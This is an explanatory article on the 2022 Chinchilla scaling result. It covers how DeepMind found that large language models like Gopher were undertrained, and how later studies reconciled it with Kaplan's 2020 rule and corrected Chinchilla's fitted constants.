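# The 2022 Chinchilla result as a one-time gain in training efficiency

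## What set the size of a language model before 2022?

Chinchilla is a large language model that DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, presented in March 2022. The name now also refers to a finding about how to divide training compute between model size and amount of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued that the largest language models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, and that a smaller model trained on more text would have done better with the same compute. They tested this claim by training Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, and used about the same amount of compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried.

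Most of that improvement came from splitting the same budget differently, so the episode is a fairly clean example of how much a single idea can add to AI capability. The idea makes sense only in light of the practice it corrected, which was based on a 2020 paper and a handful of quantities.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a short word, a fragment of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text with an average of 1.4 tokens per word, so a token is on average a little under three quarters of an English word.

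The size of a language model is its number of parameters, N. Parameters are the values inside the model that training adjusts. During training, a computer runs the model over a large body of text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that comes next, and shifts all the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

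The loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.3 for one tenth, and zero for certainty. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. It can never reach zero on real text, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will go on. The part that a larger model or more data could still remove is the reducible loss. Developers care about the loss because it tracks how well a model performs useful tasks. When OpenAI built GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that falls in loss went together with steady gains across a broad range of language tasks.

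### What a training run costs

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as much again, 4N. Each training token therefore costs about 6N operations, and the training compute C of a whole run is

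C ≈ 6 × N × D.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (174.6 billion before rounding), and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Six times 174.6 billion times 300 billion is 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the training compute that Brown and colleagues report. A machine doing a million billion operations per second would need ten years to do that many. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the network relates the tokens of a passage to one another, but Brown and colleagues note that this typically adds less than 10% for models of this kind.

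Developers usually know their compute budget before they start training. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the budget follows from how many chips a developer has and for how long, and that a run at the largest scale is generally too expensive to do twice. Once the compute C is fixed, so is the product of the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D, so a larger model has to be trained on less text. With GPT-3's compute, OpenAI could have trained a model of 350 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, or one of 70 billion parameters on about 750 billion.

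With a fixed amount of compute, a very small model soon lacks the capacity to benefit from more text, and a very large one uses up the compute while its loss is still falling fast. The split between model size and training text that gives the lowest loss lies between these extremes and is called compute-optimal. Finding it means choosing the parameter count N and the token count D that minimise the loss L(N, D) while keeping 6ND equal to the compute C. A model trained on fewer tokens than is compute-optimal for its size is undertrained.

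### The rule of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave the first widely used answer. They trained many models, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss followed power laws, in which each doubling of parameters or data lowers the loss by a fixed percentage. With ample text, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling N lowered the loss by about 5%. With a large model and limited text, it was proportional to D^−0.095, where D is the size of the dataset in tokens, so doubling D lowered the loss by about 6%.

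Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, for a given compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens only as C^0.27. Under this Kaplan rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on about 1.8 times the tokens, using Hoffmann and colleagues' later rounding. With a thousand times the compute, the model should be about 155 times larger and trained on about 6.5 times the tokens.

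The advice to spend extra compute mostly on larger models seems to conflict with the two power laws. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes this apparent contradiction: the exponent for data is larger than the one for model size, which suggests that adding text should help more. But the law for data describes models that train on a limited text until the loss stops improving, and training that long is an inefficient use of a fixed compute budget. To decide how to divide a fixed budget, Kaplan and colleagues used another equation, in which the loss is the sum of two terms. One depends on the model's size and shrinks slowly, with an exponent of about 0.076. The other depends on the number of training steps and shrinks with an exponent of 0.76, ten times larger. Long training soon brings the second term close to zero, and after that only a larger model helps much.

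With compute fixed, enlarging the model lowers the first term but raises the second, because the same compute covers fewer training steps. Their sum is smallest when the second term is a tenth of the first, so the optimum is to stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues guessed that researchers normally stopped at 2%. They calculated that, compared with this practice, their recipe needed 2.7 times the parameters and 7.7 times fewer steps, and reached the same loss with 65% less compute.

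The advice also had a practical advantage. Most of the additional text could go into larger batches, a batch being the tokens that the computer processes between one update of the parameters and the next. Chips can process parts of a batch in parallel, whereas updates have to happen one after another. Under the Kaplan rule, the number of updates hardly grows with compute, so a laboratory with enough chips could train a far bigger model without waiting much longer. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

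Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of their laws and that, without one, it was hard to know when to trust them. Their largest model was also more than a hundred times smaller than GPT-3, so using their rule at that scale meant extrapolating a long way. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the extrapolation failed.

### Bigger models, the same 300 billion tokens

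Language models were already growing before Kaplan's analysis offered a rule for their size. Brown and colleagues trace the growth from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 1.5 billion in 2019 and 17 billion early in 2020, just before their own model reached 175 billion. The rule changed how much text was used to train a model of a given size. Brown and colleagues credit Kaplan's analysis for their decision to train much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. They compare RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, with a smaller member of the GPT-3 family, which has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The two runs used roughly the same compute.

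Other laboratories followed. The table shows the five models that Hoffmann and colleagues list as among the largest dense models of the time. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. The last column is D divided by N.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
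| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG 530B | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |

The figure for LaMDA, a dialogue model, is doubtful. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 674 billion training tokens for it, which would make its ratio about 5. The same paper lists 325 billion for Gopher, which barely changes that model's ratio. Even with the higher LaMDA figure, every ratio in the table is far below the roughly 20 that the Chinchilla paper later arrived at.

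The models in the table vary almost fourfold in size, but all except LaMDA were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The pattern also holds within single projects. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens each, so the ratio of tokens to parameters ran from 2,400 for the smallest, which had 125 million parameters, to 1.7 for the largest. That was a sensible design for studying the effect of size alone. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes a similar family from DeepMind, with six models ranging from 44 million parameters up to Gopher.

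Developers already had enough text to train for longer, so a shortage of text does not explain the constant figure. OpenAI had assembled about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, and the training run used less than half of the largest part, a filtered collection of web pages. Google had 2.81 trillion tokens for LaMDA, according to *LaMDA* (2022), several times what the model used on either count. Developers put the compute into parameters because the best available analysis recommended it, and Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that they also copied GPT-3's training setup. Much of the engineering effort also went into making models larger. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) starts its account of MT-NLG with the infrastructure and the methods for spreading so large a model across many chips.

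All this was close to the Kaplan rule but did not match it exactly. For GPT-3's compute budget, the constants published by Kaplan and colleagues give a model of roughly 310 to 520 billion parameters trained on 100 to 170 billion tokens, depending on the batch size. GPT-3 was smaller and was trained on more text, 300 billion tokens. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum post, applied the same scaling laws and so described this as "inefficiently much data". In 2022 DeepMind would make the opposite complaint, that large models were trained on too little data.

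The later models departed from the rule in the other direction. By the 6ND formula, MT-NLG took about 2.7 times the compute of GPT-3. For that increase, the rule called for 2.1 times the parameters and 1.3 times the tokens, but Microsoft and NVIDIA tripled the parameters and used a tenth fewer tokens. The rule therefore explains why developers prioritized larger models over more data, but the choice of 300 billion tokens looks more like a convention.

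### Counting an improvement in compute

Loss is an awkward unit for measuring the benefit of a better split between model size and training data, because the same small drop can take little compute for a small model and an enormous amount for a large one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, measure the benefit in compute instead. If a method achieves the same result as another with half the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is a factor of two.

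Suppose a laboratory needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss, then finds a training method that needs only 5 × 10^21. The compute-equivalent gain is 2. The laboratory can reach the same loss with half the compute, or it can use the full 10^22 FLOP with the new method and get a model that would have needed 2 × 10^22 with the old one. In the second case, its effective compute is 2 × 10^22, which is the physical compute multiplied by the gain. If another improvement had a gain of 1.5, and the two did not interfere with each other, effective compute would rise to 3 × 10^22 on the same chips.

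The idea is older than today's language models. Ho and colleagues cite a 2020 study of image recognition in which Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, now took 44 times less compute.

A gain in effective compute lowers the loss less than one might expect. On the 2020 trend, loss falls as the 0.05th power of compute, so doubling effective compute lowers it by about 3%. A gain measured at one scale may also not hold at another, because a method that halves the compute needed to train a small model can save a larger or smaller share for a big one. For example, Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the 2022 Chinchilla correction at two to four times for the frontier models of the time, depending on model size.

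## What did the Chinchilla experiments find?

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and text. The models had between 70 million and just over 16 billion parameters, and each processed between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The largest was about ten times the size of the largest model in Kaplan's study. The team estimated the best split in three ways, then trained Chinchilla as a full-scale test.

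### The lowest point on any training curve

A training run yields a loss at every stage, so a single run indicates how well a model of that size performs after 10^19 FLOP, 10^20 FLOP and so on. The team trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, four times at each size, with the longest run planned for 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. They then plotted all the loss curves against compute. Small models improve quickly at first but soon level off, and larger models overtake them one after another as compute grows. At 1,500 levels of compute, the team recorded which model size had the lowest loss and how many tokens that model had processed.

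Each model size needed four separate runs because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually start it high and lower it during training, here by a factor of ten, and a model gets close to its best loss only towards the end of that schedule. Stopping a long run halfway therefore gives a worse model than a run planned to be half as long. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly hurt the result. All the points on the lower edge came from the last 15% of a run.

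In the power laws fitted to these points, the best model size and the best number of tokens both grow as C^0.50. With ten times the compute, the best model therefore has about 3.2 times the parameters and trains on about 3.2 times the tokens, compared with 5.5 and 1.8 times under the Kaplan rule. For Gopher's training compute, which the team estimated at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the best model would have 67 billion parameters and train on about 1.5 trillion tokens.

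### Nine fixed budgets

A more direct approach is to fix the compute and vary the model size. The team chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, on as many tokens as the budget allowed. This approach uses only the loss at the end of each run, so it produces fewer data points than the training curves do, but each comes from a fully trained model.

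At each of the nine compute budgets, final loss was lowest at a model size between the smallest and the largest tested. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, with model size on a logarithmic scale, and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. A power law fitted to the nine lowest points gave an exponent of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. Extending it to Gopher's compute gives 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

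*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is now the most widely used of the three methods. It also shows that a parabola only approximates the true shape of the valley and can slightly misplace the lowest point.

These runs used text from MassiveText, DeepMind's own collection, so the result might have been specific to that mixture. The team therefore repeated the experiment on C4, a public set of web pages, and on computer code from GitHub, with four compute budgets for each. The exponent for model size was 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on the GitHub code.

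### A formula for the loss

The team also fitted one equation to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. It reflects the unpredictability of the text. Its fitted value was 1.69, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 18%. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the developer trains them. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The sum of these last two terms is the reducible loss. The other fitted constants were A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

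The exponents α and β determine how quickly each term shrinks. Doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about a fifth, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by slightly less. Theory for simplified cases suggests exponents of about one half, so both terms shrank more slowly in the study than that theory predicts.

The best split follows from the formula with a little calculus. If the compute is fixed at C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

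L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

Making the model 1% larger reduces the size term by about α per cent. It also takes away 1% of the tokens, which increases the data term by about β per cent. The loss is lowest where these two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Substituting D = C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b,

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

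The exponent for model size, a, has β, from the data term, in its numerator. If extra text reduces the loss only slowly, β is small, and a developer needs much more text to keep the two terms in balance, which leaves less of any added compute for parameters. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the model and its text should grow in equal proportion. The fitted values of α and β are close to equal, and Hoffmann and colleagues report a = 0.46 and b = 0.54.

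Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered more precise constants from the Chinchilla paper's source file, including α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. With these, G is 1.30, and the best model size for Gopher's compute is 40 billion parameters, trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Rounding α and β to two decimal places lowers the best size to 32 billion, because the calculation extrapolates so far.

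The formula also splits a model's loss into its sources. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size term is 0.053 and the data term is 0.221, so the shortage of text added about four times as much to the loss as the limit on size. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are 0.085 and 0.142. The size term rises by 0.032 but the data term falls by 0.078, which lowers the total loss from 1.967 to 1.921. At the formula's optimum of 40 billion parameters, the loss would be only slightly lower, at 1.918. Missing the best size by a factor of less than two therefore raises the loss very little, but Gopher was too large by a factor of seven on this estimate.

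### How far the three methods agree

The table compares the three results with the Kaplan rule. The last column shows the best model size for Gopher's compute. The Kaplan figure is extrapolated from the 4.68 billion parameters the rule gives at 10^21 FLOP, using its exponent of 0.73.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best size at Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest point on the training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
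| Nine fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
| Kaplan rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 480 billion |

DeepMind's three estimates implied that Gopher was between four and seven times too large, while the Kaplan rule implied that it was too small. The exponent from the fixed-budget runs stayed between 0.46 and 0.53 when the data were resampled, so chance variation among the runs cannot explain the difference from Kaplan's 0.73. The three estimates are not fully independent, because the formula uses the final losses from the other two sets of runs.

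The familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from projections like these. The training-curve method gives an optimum of 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 205 billion tokens for 10 billion parameters, and 3.7 trillion for 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. Training a model of that size on that many tokens would have taken about 12 times the compute OpenAI spent on GPT-3. A compute-optimal model as large as Gopher would have needed 17 times Gopher's compute and 5.9 trillion tokens, more than twice the number in all of MassiveText.

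The methods' recommendations differ more at larger scales. For a model of 1 trillion parameters, the recommended amount of training text is 21 trillion tokens using the training curves, 27 trillion using the fixed budgets and 94 trillion using the formula. Part of this gap came from a fitting error, which Besiroglu and colleagues later traced to software that stopped before finding the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that, on logarithmic scales, the line relating the best model size to compute bent slightly downwards, which would make the best size for very large budgets smaller than a simple power law suggests.

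Before committing to a large model, the team ran a small test at 10^21 FLOP. They trained one model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the Kaplan recommendation, and another of 2.80 billion, close to the team's own. That budget allows about 35 billion tokens for the larger model and 60 billion for the smaller one, by the 6ND formula. Both models had the same depth-to-width ratio, batch size and maximum learning rate. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

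### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind repeated that comparison with Chinchilla, using nearly 600 times the compute. The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, and DeepMind chose 70 billion, partly because a smaller model would have needed even more text. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but each is half as wide. DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, compared with about one per parameter for Gopher.

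The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests. For MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the models saw five worked examples before each question, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Task | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied language and reasoning tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension at high-school level | 71.6 | 82.3 |
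| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions, answered from memory after 64 examples | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions, without examples | 29.5 | 43.6 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 81.8 | 81.8 |

The gains were largest in reading comprehension and recalling facts, and small on some tests of common sense. Chinchilla's MMLU score was above the 63.4% that forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. Chinchilla also predicted the next token better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a collection of texts used to test language models.

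Chinchilla also compared well with MT-NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters and, by the 6ND formula, took about one and a half times as much compute to train. Chinchilla scored higher on LAMBADA and on three of the four common-sense tests given to both models. On the fourth, PIQA, MT-NLG was ahead by 0.2 points.

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on some tests. It scored lower in four MMLU subjects (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic) and the same in machine learning and medical genetics. Neither model got more than 43% right in any of those four subjects. On BIG-bench, Chinchilla was worse at 4 of the 62 tasks. It scored much lower on two of them, detecting dark humour (66.2% against Gopher's 83.1%) and "crash blossoms", which are headlines that readers can easily misread (47.6% against 63.6%). The other two involved mathematical induction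 and logical arguments, but Chinchilla improved on several other reasoning tasks, so these results do not show a general weakness in logic. Its unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's, according to an automatic classifier.

The result compares models trained with equal compute. A model with a poor balance of parameters and training tokens can still perform better if it uses much more compute. At about the same time, Google presented PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 768 billion tokens. It used about five times Chinchilla's compute and beat it on a range of tasks. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) wrote that their methods also predicted this. They estimated that the best use of PaLM's compute would have been to train a 140-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens.

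### Other explanations for the gain

DeepMind trained only two comparable models at this scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and trained each once. Gopher's compute was 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, and DeepMind ran nothing in between to test the trend. The comparison confirms that Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, but not that 70 billion parameters was the best size. A model with 40 or 100 billion parameters might have done about as well.

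The two runs also differed in ways other than model size and amount of text. For Chinchilla, DeepMind used AdamW, a newer version of the optimiser (the procedure that uses prediction errors to update the parameters), and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. It also modified the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, a change that helped with mathematics and chemistry in particular. The mix of text shifted slightly, with books rising from 27% to 30% and web pages falling from 48% to 45%.

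Some of these changes improved the model by themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 680-million-parameter model both ways, and the new optimiser and the more precise copy clearly gave a lower loss. They did not measure how much of Chinchilla's advantage came from such changes, which would have required training a second Gopher with the new settings. The small test at 10^21 FLOP is better evidence for the effect of the split, because the team tried to keep everything else the same. The split therefore helps on its own, but its effect is somewhat smaller than the full gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

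Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two runs as using equal compute, but the 6ND formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, about 17% more. Cutting Chinchilla's training text to 1.2 trillion tokens would equalize the compute. The fitted formula predicts that this would raise its loss by about 0.006, a small part of the predicted gap of 0.046 between the two models.

Larger training sets also raise the risk of leakage, in which a test passage appears in the training text and the model has in effect seen the answer. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text from the same collection, which increased this risk. DeepMind had removed documents that closely resembled test items, but *Scaling Language Models* describes this filter as covering only tests that existed before DeepMind assembled MassiveText in November 2020, and the Pile came later. Because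 of possible leakage, Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the Pile and more on tests such as MMLU and BIG-bench, where they were less concerned about it. Some BIG-bench tasks use problems written specially for the test. Chinchilla gained 7.6 points on MMLU and 10.7 on BIG-bench, so leakage is unlikely to be the main explanation, though nobody has ruled out a contribution.

The analysis also assumes that every token is new to the model. Hoffmann and colleagues list this among the study's limits, because the runs behind the three estimates used less than one full pass over the data. Repeated text should improve a model less than new text, but the formula has no term for repetition. Chinchilla itself was trained on some repeated text. Its 1.4 trillion tokens equaled about 60% of MassiveText, but DeepMind drew more heavily on some parts, so training covered the main collection of web pages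 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times.

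## Why was the earlier rule wrong, and has the new one held up?

Kaplan's team found that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann's team, studying similar networks, found about C^0.50. The disagreement stayed unexplained until 2024, when two groups independently traced it to which parameters Kaplan's team had counted in its 2020 experiments and how it had set up its smallest runs.

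### A schedule longer than the run

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the learning-rate schedule had caused the error. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length, so their short runs ended with the learning rate still high and performed worse than they could have. If this hurt the shortest runs most, small budgets would have seemed to need more text than they did, and the best amount of text would have seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

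In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) point out that Hoffmann's team had shown that a mismatched learning-rate schedule raises the loss, but nobody had shown that it changes the best split between parameters and text. Kaplan's schedule lasted 131 billion tokens. Porian and colleagues found that, at budgets like those of the 2020 study, it was never best to train on more than 10 billion tokens, and by that point the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Nearly all the relevant runs therefore had an almost constant learning rate, so the missing decay probably hurt short and long runs to a similar degree.

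### Parameters left out of the count

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) looked instead at how model size was defined. Every language model has a table of embeddings, which converts each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers the network can process. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out when they counted parameters and compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them.

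In a large model the choice hardly matters, because the rest of the network grows much faster than the table. Using the models from the Chinchilla study, Pearce and Song fitted this relation between the full count and the count without embeddings, N:

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3).

Embeddings add less than 4% to the parameter count of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they make up half of a model with about 10 million and more than four fifths of one with 1 million. Kaplan's smallest model had 768 parameters, not counting embeddings.

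Leaving out the table makes small models look smaller than they are, so model size appears to grow faster than it does. If N rises tenfold from 1 million to 10 million, the total rises only about 3.5 times, from 5.7 million to 20 million. The effect on the exponent follows from the Chinchilla loss formula. In a very small model almost all parameters are embeddings, so the total is roughly proportional to N^(1/3), and the size term shrinks as N^(−α/3) instead of N^(−α). The exponent for model size, normally β/(α + β), becomes

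β/(α/3 + β).

With the corrected constants given below, the exponent is 0.76 for tiny models and 0.51 for large ones. No single power law fits the whole range, but a researcher who studies only small models can easily fit one to their results.

Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate the training curves Kaplan's team would have measured, for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, again not counting embeddings. A power law fitted through the best points had an exponent of 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. Even if the Chinchilla formula were exactly true, leaving out embeddings in models of this size would have led to something very close to the Kaplan rule. The same adjustments also explain most of the difference between the two teams' estimates of how quickly loss falls with compute.

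Pearce and Song then trained five models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had much less effect. The exponent was 0.46 with one decaying schedule per model size, as in the 2020 study, and 0.49 with six run lengths per size and a matching schedule for each, as in the Chinchilla study. Hoffmann's explanation predicts a fall rather than this slight rise. The experiment can't settle the matter alone, because the models were tiny and read passages of just 16 tokens.

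### Rerunning the 2020 experiment

Porian and colleagues worked at a scale closer to Kaplan's, with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first copied the main settings of the 2020 study, then corrected its suspected faults one at a time. They started from an exponent of 0.88 because Kaplan's team had measured that value directly, using a single batch size. Kaplan's team later adjusted it to the familiar 0.73 by estimating what smaller batches would have achieved.

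The table gives the exponent for model size after each change, on two collections of web text. Each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
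| Batch size and optimiser tuned, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count this layer, perhaps because it shared its parameters with the embedding table. Looking up an embedding takes almost no compute, but the last layer uses all its parameters in multiplications for every token. In Porian's models, leaving it out understated the compute by roughly 10% for the largest and 90% for the smallest. Pearce and Song found essentially the same fault, which is expressed here as missing compute.

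Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. Kaplan's team used 3,000 updates of warm-up, or about 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. A small model on a small budget should have finished training by the end of warm-up. It did better with extra text only because it could then train past the warm-up, and beyond that point the best amount of text grew slowly with compute. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

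The batches were also too large for small models. Kaplan's batches held about half a million tokens, so a small model trained on the best amount of text for its size received only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues used about 41,000 tokens per batch for their smallest model and 1.3 million for their largest, and adjusted the learning rate and the optimiser's smoothing to match. On the RefinedWeb dataset, the best ratio stayed between 14 and 16 tokens per parameter across all compute budgets, compared with 8 to 1,536 in the replication of the 2020 study. The new trend, extended to Chinchilla's compute, gave a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

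As a check, they kept the tuned settings but went back to the long warm-up and again left the last layer uncounted. The exponent rose to 0.72, almost exactly Kaplan's adjusted figure, so they probably had not missed a major cause.

The last layer accounts for 0.13 of the total fall of 0.34 on RefinedWeb, the warm-up for 0.10, the tuning for 0.07 and the decay for 0.03. Making the corrections in a different order might divide the fall differently. Still, both 2024 studies conclude that learning-rate decay did not cause the difference between the two rules. Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right if "schedule" includes the warm-up, but their evidence came only from varying the decay. Decay does produce a better model, especially at larger budgets, but it barely changes the best split.

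All these faults matter less as models grow, because the last layer becomes a negligible part of the network and a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of the run. Kaplan and colleagues got the 2020 rule wrong because they extrapolated from models small enough for these details to matter. Henighan and colleagues seemed to confirm the rule that same year when they found roughly the same exponent, 0.73, for several other kinds of data. But Porian and colleagues note that that study also left the last layer uncounted and used a long warm-up.

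Finding the better rule took relatively little compute. Porian et al. used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for all their experiments, roughly 1% of the compute used to train GPT-3. They had the advantage of knowing which answer to look for, but in principle a laboratory could have made the correction in 2020.

### Correcting Chinchilla's own constants

Besiroglu and colleagues found the fitting error in Chinchilla's loss formula by recovering the data from a chart in the paper. The chart's file stored each training run as a coloured dot. The dot's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five with unusually high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. When they fitted the same formula to the other 240, they got different constants from the published ones.

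| Constant | Original | Corrected | Standard error of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (loss that remains) | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A (size coefficient) | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B (data coefficient) | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| α (size exponent) | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β (data exponent) | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting software stopped too soon because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. Rounding β in the printed paper made the fit even worse, raising the data term by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens.

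Besiroglu and colleagues were suspicious partly because the stated uncertainty was so small. Hoffmann's team gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size, which would take about 600,000 training runs to achieve, and they probably had fewer than 500. They had estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to resampled data, but each refit also stopped early, close to its starting values, so the results barely differed. The corrected exponent is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018.

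These corrections strengthened the Chinchilla rule. Besiroglu calculated that the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants imply about 20. For Gopher's compute, they give a model of 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla's size and training data. For a model of 1 trillion parameters, the recommended training data falls from 94 trillion tokens to about 16 trillion. The corrected constants also lower the estimate of how much compute the new rule saved.

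### Could Chinchilla's parameter counts be wrong too?

Kaplan's team had gone wrong because of a miscount, so Hoffmann's counts might be wrong too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used the published dimensions of the 50 models listed in the Chinchilla paper to recalculate their sizes. With the standard formula, all 50 results differed from the listed sizes, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. A slightly altered formula reproduced 44 of the listed sizes, which suggests that DeepMind had counted the attention layers in an unusual way.

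The discrepancy had little effect on the result. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the loss formula with each of the three sets of model sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. It fell by between 0.6 and 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, and the sizes from the standard formula gave the flattest trend.

They then distorted the sizes on purpose, in four ways:

- Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the level of the best ratio but left it constant across budgets.
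- Adding random noise widened the uncertainty and raised the ratio.
- Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model, or subtracting one, made the best ratio rise or fall with compute.
- Stretching or compressing the range of sizes also tilted the trend.

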